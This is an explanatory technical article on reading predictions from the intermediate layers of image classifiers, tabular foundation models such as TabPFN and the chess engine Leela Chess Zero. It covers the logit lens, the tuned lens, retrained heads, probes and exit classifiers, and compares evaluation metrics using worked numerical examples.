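# Reading Predictions from the Intermediate Layers of Vision, Tabular and Other Non-Language Neural Networks

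## Networks, layers and output heads

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list to the next, and only the last layer turns the list into an answer. Researchers can also stop partway, feed the intermediate list into that last layer and read the resulting answer. This has been a common way to study language models since 2020. Researchers have done the same with image classifiers, networks that fill in a missing column of a table and a chess engine, mostly to learn at what depth a usable answer first appears and whether the later layers depend on it.

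*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024) gives an example using a photograph of a cat. The classifier has a stack of similar blocks and sorts pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Joseph fed the intermediate result from just before block 9 directly into the classification layer, skipping the remaining blocks. The prediction was a dog, but when Joseph used the result from one block later, it was a cat. Joseph had not retrained anything, and the classification layer had never received intermediate results during training, so a meaningless prediction would not have been surprising, but the first prediction was much closer to correct than that.

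### From a hidden state to a probability

A layer's hidden state is the list of numbers it passes on. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) write a network as a chain of functions, F_final(F_M(… F_1(x))), where x is the input and F_1 to F_M are the layers. F_final is the output head, which turns the last hidden state into scores for the possible answers. Papers on tabular models usually call the output head the decoder.

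In the simplest case, the head is a table of numbers with one row per class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, write an image classifier's prediction as softmax(E · x), where E is that table and x is the last hidden state. The head multiplies the hidden state by a class's row, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the class's logit. A row that points the same way as the hidden state gives a high logit, which is why Vilas and colleagues treat each row as a prototype of its class.

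Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Take a toy classifier with three classes and hidden states of only two numbers. Its last hidden state for some picture is (2, 1), and an earlier layer had produced (0.5, 1). The same head, applied to both, gives this:

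| Class | Row of the head | Logit from (0.5, 1) | Probability | Logit from (2, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 33% | 2 | 72% |
| Dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 55% | 1 | 27% |
| Car | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 12% | −2 | 1% |

The top prediction is "dog" from the earlier state and "cat" from the last one, as in Joseph's photograph. The logit for "dog" is 1 in both states, but its probability halves. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a class can lose probability simply because another class's logit has risen.

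This method of applying the network's own, unchanged head to an earlier hidden state is called the logit lens. The toy example assumes that the two states have the same length and that their numbers mean the same thing, but neither assumption holds for neural networks in general.

### Residual connections

It is roughly true of many modern networks because of a design that researchers introduced for a different purpose, which was to make very deep networks easier to train. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The 34-layer network's top answer was wrong 28.54% of the time, against 27.94% for the 18-layer one. It also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting was not the cause. The 34-layer network could have matched the 18-layer one by copying its layers and letting the extra layers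 pass their input through unchanged, but training evidently failed to find that solution.

He and colleagues made passing the input through the default. A residual block computes

y = F(x) + x,

where F is the part that the block learns. A block with nothing to contribute only has to push F to zero. With these shortcuts the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, now well below the 27.88% of its 18-layer counterpart.

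For a stack of such blocks, write h(i) for the hidden state that enters block i and F(i) for the update that the block computes from it. Then h(i+1) = h(i) + F(i), and the last state is

h(L) = h(i) + F(i) + F(i+1) + … + F(L−1).

The last state is therefore any earlier state plus the corrections added after it. Many papers call this running sum the residual stream. In the toy example the correction is (1.5, 0). Because the head only multiplies and adds, one can apply it to the correction alone. The correction raises the logit for "cat" by 1.5, leaves "dog" unchanged and lowers "car" by 1.5. Applying the head to an earlier state leaves out the later corrections.

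*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) analyses how training shapes these corrections. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If an update is small, the loss after a block is approximately the loss before it plus the dot product of F(i) and the gradient. Training lowers the final loss, so it favours updates that point against the gradient, and each block tends to make the hidden state slightly better suited to the head.

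Jastrzębski and colleagues then measured the angle between each block's update and the gradient in image classifiers. The updates did point against the gradient, most clearly in the later blocks. In some of the networks, the first few blocks changed the hidden state by up to twice its own length, and removing the very first ruined the accuracy, while most later blocks made small changes and could each be removed with little effect on accuracy. This suggests that the final head would do badly near the input and improve in small steps near the end. They also attached the final classifier after each block in the last part of the network and saw accuracy rise gradually, about three years before the technique got its present name.

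### Networks for images and for tables

Those experiments used convolutional networks, the older of the two main designs for images. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each position, so the hidden state is a grid with one number per filter at every position. The grid shrinks through the network while the number of filters grows. In the 50-layer network of He and colleagues, it goes from 56 × 56 positions with 256 numbers each to 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 each. The network averages the last grid over its positions and passes the resulting 2,048 numbers to a head with 1,000 outputs. An early state averaged the same way has only 256 numbers, so the head cannot take it as input. The unchanged head works only within the last stage, where the sizes no longer change, and researchers have to fit a new classifier for earlier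 stages.

Vision transformers do not have this problem. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the standard design for language models, to pieces of an image instead of words. The network cuts a picture into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, so a 224 × 224 pixel picture yields 196 patches. It converts each patch into a vector, adds information about the patch's position and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. In each block, an attention step updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, then a small network processes each vector separately. Both steps have residual connections. In the base model, the vectors are 768 numbers long in all 12 blocks, so the output head can take any of them as input.

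The head normally receives only the class token, after the last block and a normalisation step that rescales the vector. Because of that step, the contributions of the blocks no longer add up exactly as they did in the toy example. The class token starts out the same for every image and collects information about the picture only through attention, so a prediction from it before the first block would be the same for every picture. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens in its usual form for these networks, applying the classifier head and then softmax to the class token at each layer. Joseph also applied the head to the image patches, although the head had never received a patch in training. For a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the head still classified the final-layer patches showing the cat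 as cat and those showing the toilet as toilet.

Tabular foundation models are also transformers, but their input is a whole dataset. Suppose a hospital has a table with one row per patient, columns for measurements and a last column for the diagnosis. Conventionally, the hospital would train a new model on that table. A tabular foundation model instead takes the table as input and predicts the missing diagnoses without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The rows with a known diagnosis are the support rows, and the rows without one are the query rows. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, describe in-context learning as a learned approximation to Bayesian inference, in which the support rows are the evidence and the model returns probabilities for the query rows.

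The ability comes from pretraining on a very large number of artificial tables. The developers of TabPFN, the best-known model of this kind, generate these tables from random structural causal models, which are invented sets of cause-and-effect relationships in which some columns determine others. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies TabPFN without fine-tuning to a subject its developers presumably never had in mind.

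The form of the hidden state differs between TabPFN versions. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first TabPFN kept one vector per table row, the second kept one per cell or pair of cells and alternated attention between rows and columns, and TabPFN-3 compresses each row into a vector and then compares rows. Newer models are also larger and accept larger tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists limits of 1,000 rows and 100 columns for the original model and a million rows and 6,000 columns for the new one, which has 220 million parameters. The latest version in Balef and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements is TabPFN-2.5, which has about 11 million parameters, so their results may not apply to the newest versions.

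### The logit lens and its move away from language

The name "logit lens" comes from *interpreting GPT*, an August 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist about OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,257. A single matrix turns each input token into a vector, 1,600 numbers long in the largest version, and the same matrix, transposed, turns the final vector into logits for the next token. Nostalgebraist applied the transposed matrix to the vectors in the middle as well. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right general kind, and then predictions close to the final one, often well before the last layer. In a sentence that began "We train GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers gave "oreceptor" and later ones gave "oregressive".

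The post also explains why this could have failed. A network might rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. All the information would survive, but the final matrix would produce meaningless output from every state except the last. This is less likely because residual connections make it easy to leave a vector unchanged, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over one large one. These are reasons to expect the lens to work fairly often, but they don't guarantee that it will work for a particular network. Even where it works, it only gives the model's prediction on the assumption that nothing more is added to the residual stream, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it.

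Non-language models have a small, fixed set of answers. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 categories and a model for a medical table may have two, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens can express a half-formed idea in many ways. The head can only express an early hidden state as a mixture of the available classes. Joseph points out that a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "bird" or "goldfinch", and ImageNet has no category for most of these. In one of Joseph's pictures, the prediction for the middle of a green apple was "bagel". *Decoding Vision Transformers* similarly says that the logit lens is technically easy to apply to these networks but misses much of the richness of what they represent. The small vocabulary matters less if the question is only when the correct class becomes the top prediction.

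GPT-2 uses one shared matrix for its input and output tokens, so one can check a middle layer for traces of the input as well as for guesses about the output. In a vision transformer, as Vilas and colleagues note, the matrix that converts patches into vectors is unrelated to the one that converts vectors into class scores. The lens therefore gives no view of the input side. If a layer were processing edges and textures, the lens would still return a class, with no sign that the class was irrelevant. Tabular models are a mixed case because their input includes the labels of the support rows.

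The third difference, a practical advantage, is that image collections and tables come with a correct label for each case. A text usually has several acceptable next words, and the 2020 post mostly compared GPT-2's middle layers with its final output. With labels, researchers can compare an early answer with the truth as well as with the final answer, and find cases where the early answer was right and the final one wrong. The labels are imperfect, however. ImageNet labels a photograph of a man eating a burrito "burrito", so an early layer that identifies his shirt counts as mistaken. For tables, the comparison must use only query rows, because a support row's hidden state contains the correct label from the start.

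## Ways to turn a hidden layer into a prediction

An earlier layer can contain the right answer in a form that the output head cannot use, and the logit lens then misses it. Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats and dogs and has hidden states of two numbers, (x₁, x₂). Its head uses only the first number: the logit for "cat" is x₁ and the logit for "dog" is −x₁. At some earlier layer, however, the second number separates the animals and the first has nothing to do with them:

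| Picture | Earlier state | Logit lens (sign of x₁) | New classifier (sign of x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | (1, 2) | cat | cat |
| Cat B | (−1, 2) | dog | cat |
| Dog A | (1, −2) | cat | dog |
| Dog B | (−1, −2) | dog | dog |

The logit lens gets two of the four right, which is chance, and the new classifier gets all four. The complete network may also get all four right. If a later block adds x₂ − x₁ to the first number, cat B moves from (−1, 2) to (2, 2), and the unchanged head labels it "cat". So we can't tell from a low logit lens score whether the information is missing at that layer or is there but in the wrong place for the head to use.

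Researchers have dealt with this by training an extra component for each layer. The component and its training target determine what the resulting prediction means.

### The logit lens

For a transformer, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the logit lens as

logits = LayerNorm(h) · W,

where h is the hidden state, LayerNorm is the network's final normalisation step and W is the matrix of the output head. As before, this assumes that every later layer adds zero. The method involves no training and needs no labels, except to score the result. Vilas and colleagues point out that a single pass over the test images is enough, which also makes it usable when data or computing power is scarce. It tests whether a state already fits the network's own output format.

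Setting the later layers' contribution to zero is somewhat arbitrary, as Belrose and colleagues note. Those layers may add roughly the same vector to every input. If so, the head has always received states that include this vector, and leaving it out can make the logits badly wrong even if the state is otherwise in the right format.

### The tuned lens

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens, which had worked reasonably well on GPT-2, worked less well on other language models. It gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often just the input word in more than half of the layers.

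They also found it biased. For each word in the vocabulary, they averaged the probability that the lens assigned to it over a large sample of text, and did the same for the model's final output. They compared the two averages with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q),

which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits. At 4 bits, the final output gives a word 16 times the probability that the lens gives it, on a weighted (geometric) average. The final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A similar bias in an image classifier would make the early layers favour certain classes whatever the picture showed.

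Their remedy, the tuned lens, changes the hidden state before it reaches the original head:

logits = LogitLens(A·h + b).

The vector b stands in for the average of the missing updates. The matrix A has one row and one column for each number in the hidden state, and it can move information from one axis to another. Each layer has its own A and b, which together form its translator. *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of the accompanying software, explains that the matrix is used because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. In the cat and dog example, a matrix that swaps the two numbers is enough, and b can be zero.

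Training keeps the network and its head fixed and adjusts only the translators to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the network's final output. Because that output is the target, training needs no labels. The translators start as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained them for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total, mostly on text held out from the models' own training.

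That target also determines what the method can find. Without the later block, the network in the example would answer from x₁ and be wrong about half of the pictures. A tuned lens trained to copy these answers would leave the state unchanged and be wrong about the same half, while a classifier trained on the true labels would still be right about every picture. Belrose and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because training does not push the lens to learn more than the model has learned. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) treat it as a reason not to use a tuned lens. They look for positions in which a middle layer of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero has the right move and the final output does not. Training a lens to match the final output penalises this disagreement, although the lens can still sometimes disagree with the output because it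 uses the same matrix for every input.

The tuned lens gives a good guess at the network's final answer from a partial computation. It is better for studying how that answer forms than for finding answers that the network later drops.

### The retrained head

Belrose and colleagues kept the original head partly to save parameters. In the largest GPT-2, a new output matrix for one layer would have about 80 million entries (50,257 × 1,600), while a translator has about 2.6 million (1,600 × 1,600). They also found that a new output matrix took considerably longer to train and often performed worse.

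This reason mostly disappears outside language. With 1,000 classes and hidden states of 768 numbers, a new matrix for an image classifier has 768,000 entries and a translator about 590,000. In the second version of TabPFN, the entire head has about 156,000 parameters. It is therefore affordable to give each layer its own copy of the head and train that instead:

logits = Dᵢ(hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the hidden state after layer i and Dᵢ has the same architecture as the original head but its own weights. Balef and colleagues call this both a "tabular logit lens" and a "tabular tuned lens", although it uses neither the unchanged head nor a translator.

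Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2025), in *Early Stopping Tabular In-Context Learning*, developed the method so that TabPFN could stop early and save time. They added a new head to every layer of TabPFN's second version except the last, which kept its original head, and froze the rest of the network. They trained each new head on about 820,000 artificial tables with 1,152 rows, 100 columns and up to ten classes. The training needed only one consumer graphics card, an RTX 2080.

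In 2026, Balef and colleagues followed the same recipe for six tabular models to find out how predictions form. They trained the original head further, separately for each layer, for 200 epochs of 512 steps with eight tables per step, again about 820,000 tables. The tables had 2 to 30 columns and at most 1,024 rows. Training all of a model's heads on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, took from 6.6 hours for LimiX-2M, a small model, to 18.1 hours for TabPFN-2.5, which has 24 layers.

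Training the heads requires no data from the hospital or bank whose table the model will later process. Once trained, they work on any new table, as the model does. A retrained head is therefore a fairly demanding test of whether a layer stores its answers in a form that stays the same from one dataset to the next.

The artificial tables used to train the heads came from TabICL's generator, because only TabICL and the first TabPFN have public generators. Balef and colleagues acknowledge that these tables may not be the best choice for models trained on richer ones. A head trained on unsuitable tables would make its layer look less informative than it is.

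The other feature has the opposite effect. These heads have two linear layers, presumably with a nonlinear step in between, since otherwise the two would be equivalent to one. Such a head can therefore do some computation of its own. Suppose cats sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and dogs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates them, so a linear classifier fails, but a two-layer head can learn to check whether the signs agree. A retrained head's good score can therefore partly reflect computation done by the head rather than by the layer it reads.

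### The linear probe

A linear probe replaces the head with a new classifier,

probabilities = softmax(Wᵢ · hᵢ + bᵢ),

and fits Wᵢ and bᵢ to labelled examples from the task at hand. It tests whether a linear rule can extract the answer from a layer at all, in whatever form the layer holds it. The new classifier in the cat and dog example was a probe.

The work needed for probing depends on how many layers and token positions one examines. Vilas and colleagues compared the logit lens with probes in a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, training a separate probe for every layer and token position on ten labelled images per class. With 224 × 224 pixel images, such a network has 49 patches and a class token, so 12 layers would take 600 probes. Each probe needs hidden states from the training images as well as the test images.

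In tabular models, the hidden states of the support rows contain their labels, so a probe trained on those states could read off the labels instead of learning to predict them. Balef and colleagues therefore removed half of the training rows from the support set, gave them to the model as query rows with the labels hidden, and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting states. They scored it on other query rows.

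This is a clean design, but it splits the labelled rows in half between the model and the probe, so each has fewer to learn from. The smallest table in their collection has 32 rows, which leaves about 14 for fitting the probe. On tables of that size, a low score may only mean that the probe had too few examples. For tables with a numerical target, they used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the test is no longer linear.

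A probe can find a different rule for every table, while a retrained head has to use one rule for all of them. If a layer separated healthy from ill patients along different axes in two hospitals' tables, probes could succeed on both and a retrained head might fail. This freedom is also the probe's main weakness as evidence about the network because, as Vilas and colleagues note, a probe can succeed on features that the model itself ignores. Whether this happens in practice needs a separate test.

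### Exit classifiers trained with the network

All the methods so far leave the network as it is. One can also attach classifiers to the intermediate layers and train them together with the network. The loss is then a weighted sum,

L = L_final + w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …,

in which Lᵢ measures how wrong the classifier after layer i is and wᵢ is the weight that the designers give it. The correct labels of the training data are the target for every exit.

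According to He and colleagues, designers of deep networks had earlier connected intermediate layers directly to auxiliary classifiers because gradients tended to vanish or explode on their way back from the last layer. Later designs used the classifiers as exits, so that a network could stop early. Küken and colleagues name BranchyNet, an image classifier from 2016, as a model for their own stopping rule.

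Joint training changes the hidden states themselves. The loss at an early exit pushes the layers before it to separate the classes in a form the exit can use. In the two-number example, training would move the difference between cats and dogs to whichever axis the exit classifier used. The exit's accuracy then shows how well a network can predict at that depth when it is trained to do so. It is poor evidence about an ordinary network, whose early layers only had to be useful to later ones. Belrose and colleagues rule out such methods because they require a change to the training process and so cannot be used to analyse an existing model.

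They also take more compute, since each new design requires training the whole network. Balef and colleagues report that pretraining nanoTabPFN, a small six-layer teaching version of TabPFN, took 62.3 hours on an A100, while training separate heads for the finished model took 12.9 hours.

Another version has no separate exits. It runs a single block up to six times, in both training and use, so the same head can give a prediction after any number of repetitions. Pretraining this version took 68.8 hours, slightly longer than the ordinary one.

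### Normalisation

The output head of a transformer expects a normalised state. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of the numbers in the vector, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β to each position:

LayerNorm(h) = γ · (h − μ)/σ + β.

Not every description of the logit lens includes this step. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the formula as the output matrix times the hidden state, and so do Vilas and colleagues. Without normalisation, a layer can seem more confident only because its hidden states are longer, and their length usually changes with depth. Doubling the length of a hidden state doubles all its logits. With two classes whose logits differ by 1, this changes the probabilities from 73% and 27% to 88% and 12%. The learned scale in the normalisation can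 also change which class comes first.

Where the normalisation sits inside the blocks matters even more. In a pre-norm block, each step normalises a copy of the state and adds its result to the original:

h′ = h + F(LayerNorm(h)).

The residual stream remains a plain sum, and one normalisation at the end is enough. Standard vision transformers work this way. A post-norm block normalises the sum itself:

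h′ = LayerNorm(h + F(h)).

Now every block rescales everything that came before it, so the last state is no longer the early state plus some corrections. An early state sent straight to the head misses all the later rescalings.

Leela Chess Zero uses post-norm blocks, so Sandmann and colleagues had to adapt the logit lens. To get the prediction after layer k, they set the output of every later attention and feed-forward step to zero but keep the normalisations that follow, with their learned scales, and recompute μ and σ for the shortened computation. Leela has 15 layers with two normalisations each, so a state from the fifth layer passes through 20 normalisations before it reaches the head. They apply this to all 64 squares of the board because the head that chooses moves uses all of them. The method adds no trained parameters.

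The learned shifts β of the later layers can be either kept or removed. They may help convert one layer's format into the next one's, or they may contain general expectations about chess that don't depend on the position on the board. Sandmann and colleagues removed them, and found that keeping them changed the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

Among the tabular models of Balef and colleagues, TabICL and LimiX-16M have pre-norm blocks, while the three TabPFN versions and LimiX-2M have post-norm blocks. The unchanged head might have the same problem in the first TabPFN and LimiX-2M, but it should not in the second TabPFN and TabPFN-2.5, whose normalisations have no learned scales or shifts. Normalising an already normalised vector changes nothing, so the procedure of Sandmann and colleagues would return the state it was given. Skipped normalisations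 would therefore not explain poor results from the unchanged head on the early layers of these two models.

Convolutional networks mostly use batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output in the trained network using averages stored during training. The classifier in Jastrzębski and colleagues' experiments begins with this step. Its stored averages describe the last layer's output, so the step shifts or stretches an earlier layer's output if those values are typically larger or smaller.

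### Width

In convolutional networks, the mismatch in length between early states and the head is a harder obstacle. The 50-layer network of He and colleagues has 16 residual blocks in four stages:

| Stage | Blocks | Grid | Numbers per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| 2 | 4 | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |

The logit lens covers only the three blocks of the last stage. A tuned lens could also cover earlier stages by using a non-square matrix, for example one that turns 256 numbers into 2,048. But such a matrix could not start as the identity, so the method would lose much of its appeal as a small correction.

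In principle, one could also use the network's own shortcut layers to convert the state. Where the width changes, the shortcut cannot pass x through unchanged, so the block computes y = F(x) + Wₛx, where the learned matrix Wₛ produces the new width. Setting F to zero and keeping Wₛ would carry an early state to the head, much as Sandmann and colleagues carry theirs through the normalisations. However, the result would be hard to interpret because Wₛ does far more than change the state's format. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that in networks with such shortcuts, the shortcut layers are mainly responsible for forming new representations.

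Because they attached the classifier only within the last stage, they did not examine the first 36 of the 54 blocks in one of their networks. They also built a ten-block network in which every hidden state is a 32 × 32 grid with 100 numbers per position, so the classifier fits after every block.

Training a new classifier on an earlier stage still requires a choice about how to handle the grid. A first-stage state in the 50-layer network contains 56 × 56 × 256 numbers, about 803,000, so a linear classifier for 1,000 classes that uses all of them would need about 803 million weights. Averaging over the positions first reduces this to 256,000 weights but discards where in the picture each filter responded. An early layer can then score badly because the averaging removed information that the next layer would have used.

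## Measuring when an early prediction is usable

All of these methods give a set of probabilities for each input at each layer. How good a layer looks depends on the measure, and the same eight predictions can be perfect on one measure and no better than guessing on another.

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the top answer is correct. It counts a correct answer the same at 51% confidence as at 99%, and an error the same whether the class is common or rare. If 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are ill, a model that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns about such misleadingly high accuracy in screening for rare conditions. Early layers are especially prone to this problem, because a layer whose features don't yet separate the inputs produces much the same prediction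 for all of them.

Balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight. For two classes it is

balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of positives labelled positive + share of negatives labelled negative).

The two shares are the sensitivity and the specificity. The model that labels everyone healthy has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which is chance level.

Balanced accuracy does not depend on how common each class is, even though class frequency matters a great deal in practice. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives the example of a screening model for type 1 diabetes, which affects about 0.55% of the population. The model's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, so its balanced accuracy is also 95%, but only about one in ten of the people it flags has the disease.

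### ROC AUC and the threshold

Both measures need a decision for every case. With two classes, taking the top answer means labelling a case positive when its probability is above 0.5. ROC AUC needs no such threshold. It compares every positive case with every negative one:

ROC AUC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs.

Suppose an early layer gives these probabilities to four negative and four positive cases:

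| True class | Probability of "positive" | After adding 1.1 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Negative | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Negative | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Negative | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Positive | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Positive | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The positive case scores higher in all 16 pairs, so the ROC AUC is 1.0. But no case's score reaches 0.5, so the layer labels all eight cases negative and its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

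The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). With two classes, they equal the difference between the two logits. Adding 1.1 to the log-odds of every case moves the probabilities of all the positives above 0.5 and leaves those of all the negatives below. Balanced accuracy rises to 1.0, while ROC AUC stays the same because the order of the cases has not changed.

An early layer can easily be off by a constant like this, because the logit lens leaves out anything the later layers add equally to every input. If the head only multiplies and adds, the omission shifts the log-odds of every case by the same amount (ignoring normalisation). The ranking is then already right, but many decisions may be wrong.

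### Low balanced accuracy with correct probabilities

It is tempting to conclude from a high ROC AUC and a low balanced accuracy that the probabilities are wrong. In the example they were: they averaged 0.25, although half of the cases were positive. But a model with exactly the right probabilities can score just as low. Suppose the hospital's model sorts its 1,000 patients into two groups:

| Group | Patients | Predicted probability of illness | Actually ill |
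|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| High risk | 200 | 30% | 60 |

Both probabilities are correct. No patient's probability is above 50%, so the model labels everyone healthy and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, although its ROC AUC is 0.72.

The problem here is the threshold. Catching one more of the 100 ill patients raises sensitivity by 1/100, while mislabelling one of the 900 healthy patients lowers specificity by only 1/900. If a patient's predicted probability of illness is p, labelling them ill therefore raises the expected balanced accuracy when p/100 > (1 − p)/900, or p > 0.1. This threshold equals the share of ill patients in the table, and the same rule holds for any calibrated model. With the threshold at 10%, balanced accuracy is 0.72, although plain accuracy falls from 90% to 82%.

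*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports a similar case for TabPFN-2.5. With 25 samples from one dataset, a tenth of them in the rare class, the model missed about 80% of that class at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 brought the model closer to the best possible balanced accuracy. The paper also reports that TabPFN's probabilities are poorly calibrated in general, so the threshold was probably not the only cause of the misses.

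Making the probabilities worse can even raise balanced accuracy. Adding 2.2 to the predicted log-odds of every patient in the hospital turns a risk of 5% into 32% and a risk of 30% into 79%. This raises balanced accuracy at the usual threshold to 0.72, but the patients with a predicted risk of 79% still have a real risk of 30%. Training on artificially balanced data has much the same effect. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular technique for creating extra cases of a rare class, describes experiments by Goorbergh and colleagues with logistic regression. Balancing the data did not raise ROC AUC, and it improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity only as much as moving the threshold did. The resulting models strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class.

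Balef and colleagues found layers at which the original head of a tabular model matched the retrained heads in ROC AUC but had a much lower balanced accuracy, which they attribute to poor calibration. That explanation is reasonable, because two calibrated heads that rank the cases in the same order must also give the same probabilities. It isn't proven, because two heads can have the same ROC AUC and still rank the cases differently. The tables include company bankruptcies and insurance purchases, where the positive class is presumably rare, so a threshold of 0.5 would be a poor choice at any layer. The threshold alone doesn't explain the gap, though, because the retrained heads did better on the same tables with the same threshold.

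### Confidence, entropy and calibration error

Confidence is the probability of the top answer alone. Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly, at 1 bit for two classes and about 10 bits for 1,000. In the earlier example with a cat, a dog and a car, it falls from 1.37 bits at the early state to 0.93 at the last. Calculating entropy takes no labels, so it cannot show whether an answer is right. For example, the entropy would have been the same if the last state had given 72% to "car" and 1% to "cat".

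Calibration does involve the labels. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, describe the usual version, confidence calibration, with a simple test: of all the answers given with 70% confidence, are 70% correct? The expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

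ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It makes the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right, which is 65%. With a separate bin for each group, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. If all 100 go into a single bin, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 71%, so the ECE drops to 0.07. The ECE drops because the model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and these errors partly cancel when the groups share a bin. Very narrow bins contain too few predictions to estimate accuracy reliably. Kubaty and colleagues recommend fitting the bins to the data.

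A low ECE does not mean that the predictions are informative. As Kubaty and colleagues note, a model that answers 50% for every case in a balanced two-class problem is calibrated in this sense but useless. In a less extreme example from Gao and colleagues, fine-tuning a vision transformer on heavily blurred photographs raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3%, but its ECE only went from 0.054 to 0.055. ECE also uses only the top answer, so probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1% count the same as 70%, 1% and 29%, although the second class is far more plausible in the first case.

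The hospital's model has an ECE of zero but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. For the eight cases, the ECE is 0.375 before the shift, when the four positives get the wrong label with an average confidence of 62.5%. After the shift, all eight answers are correct, but the ECE only falls to 0.325 because the layer is badly underconfident, with an average confidence of 67.5%.

### Predicting a number

Some tables have a numerical target, such as a price. The usual measure is then the root mean squared error,

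RMSE = √(mean of (prediction − true value)²),

which is in the units of the target and gives large errors extra weight. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the predictions and the true values by their ranks and measures how well the two sets of ranks agree. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a case's two ranks and n is the number of cases.

If the true values are 10, 20, 30 and 40 and a layer predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4, the Spearman correlation is a perfect 1, but the RMSE is 24.6. Predicting 25 every time would give an RMSE of 11.2 but no information about the order. Balef and colleagues use these two measures much as they use ROC AUC and balanced accuracy. If RMSE keeps falling with depth after the rank correlation has levelled off, the later layers are mostly improving the values within an order that earlier layers had already found. They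 call this calibration too, but here the term refers to the size of the predicted numbers, which ECE does not measure.

### The rank of the correct class

With 1,000 classes, an early layer may be getting closer to the right answer long before that answer comes first. Vilas and colleagues measure this progress with class identifiability. They sort the classes by logit, from highest to lowest, and calculate

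r = 1 − (position of the correct class) / (number of classes),

counting positions from zero. The score is 1 if the correct class comes first and close to 0 if it comes last. Random ordering gives about 0.5 on average.

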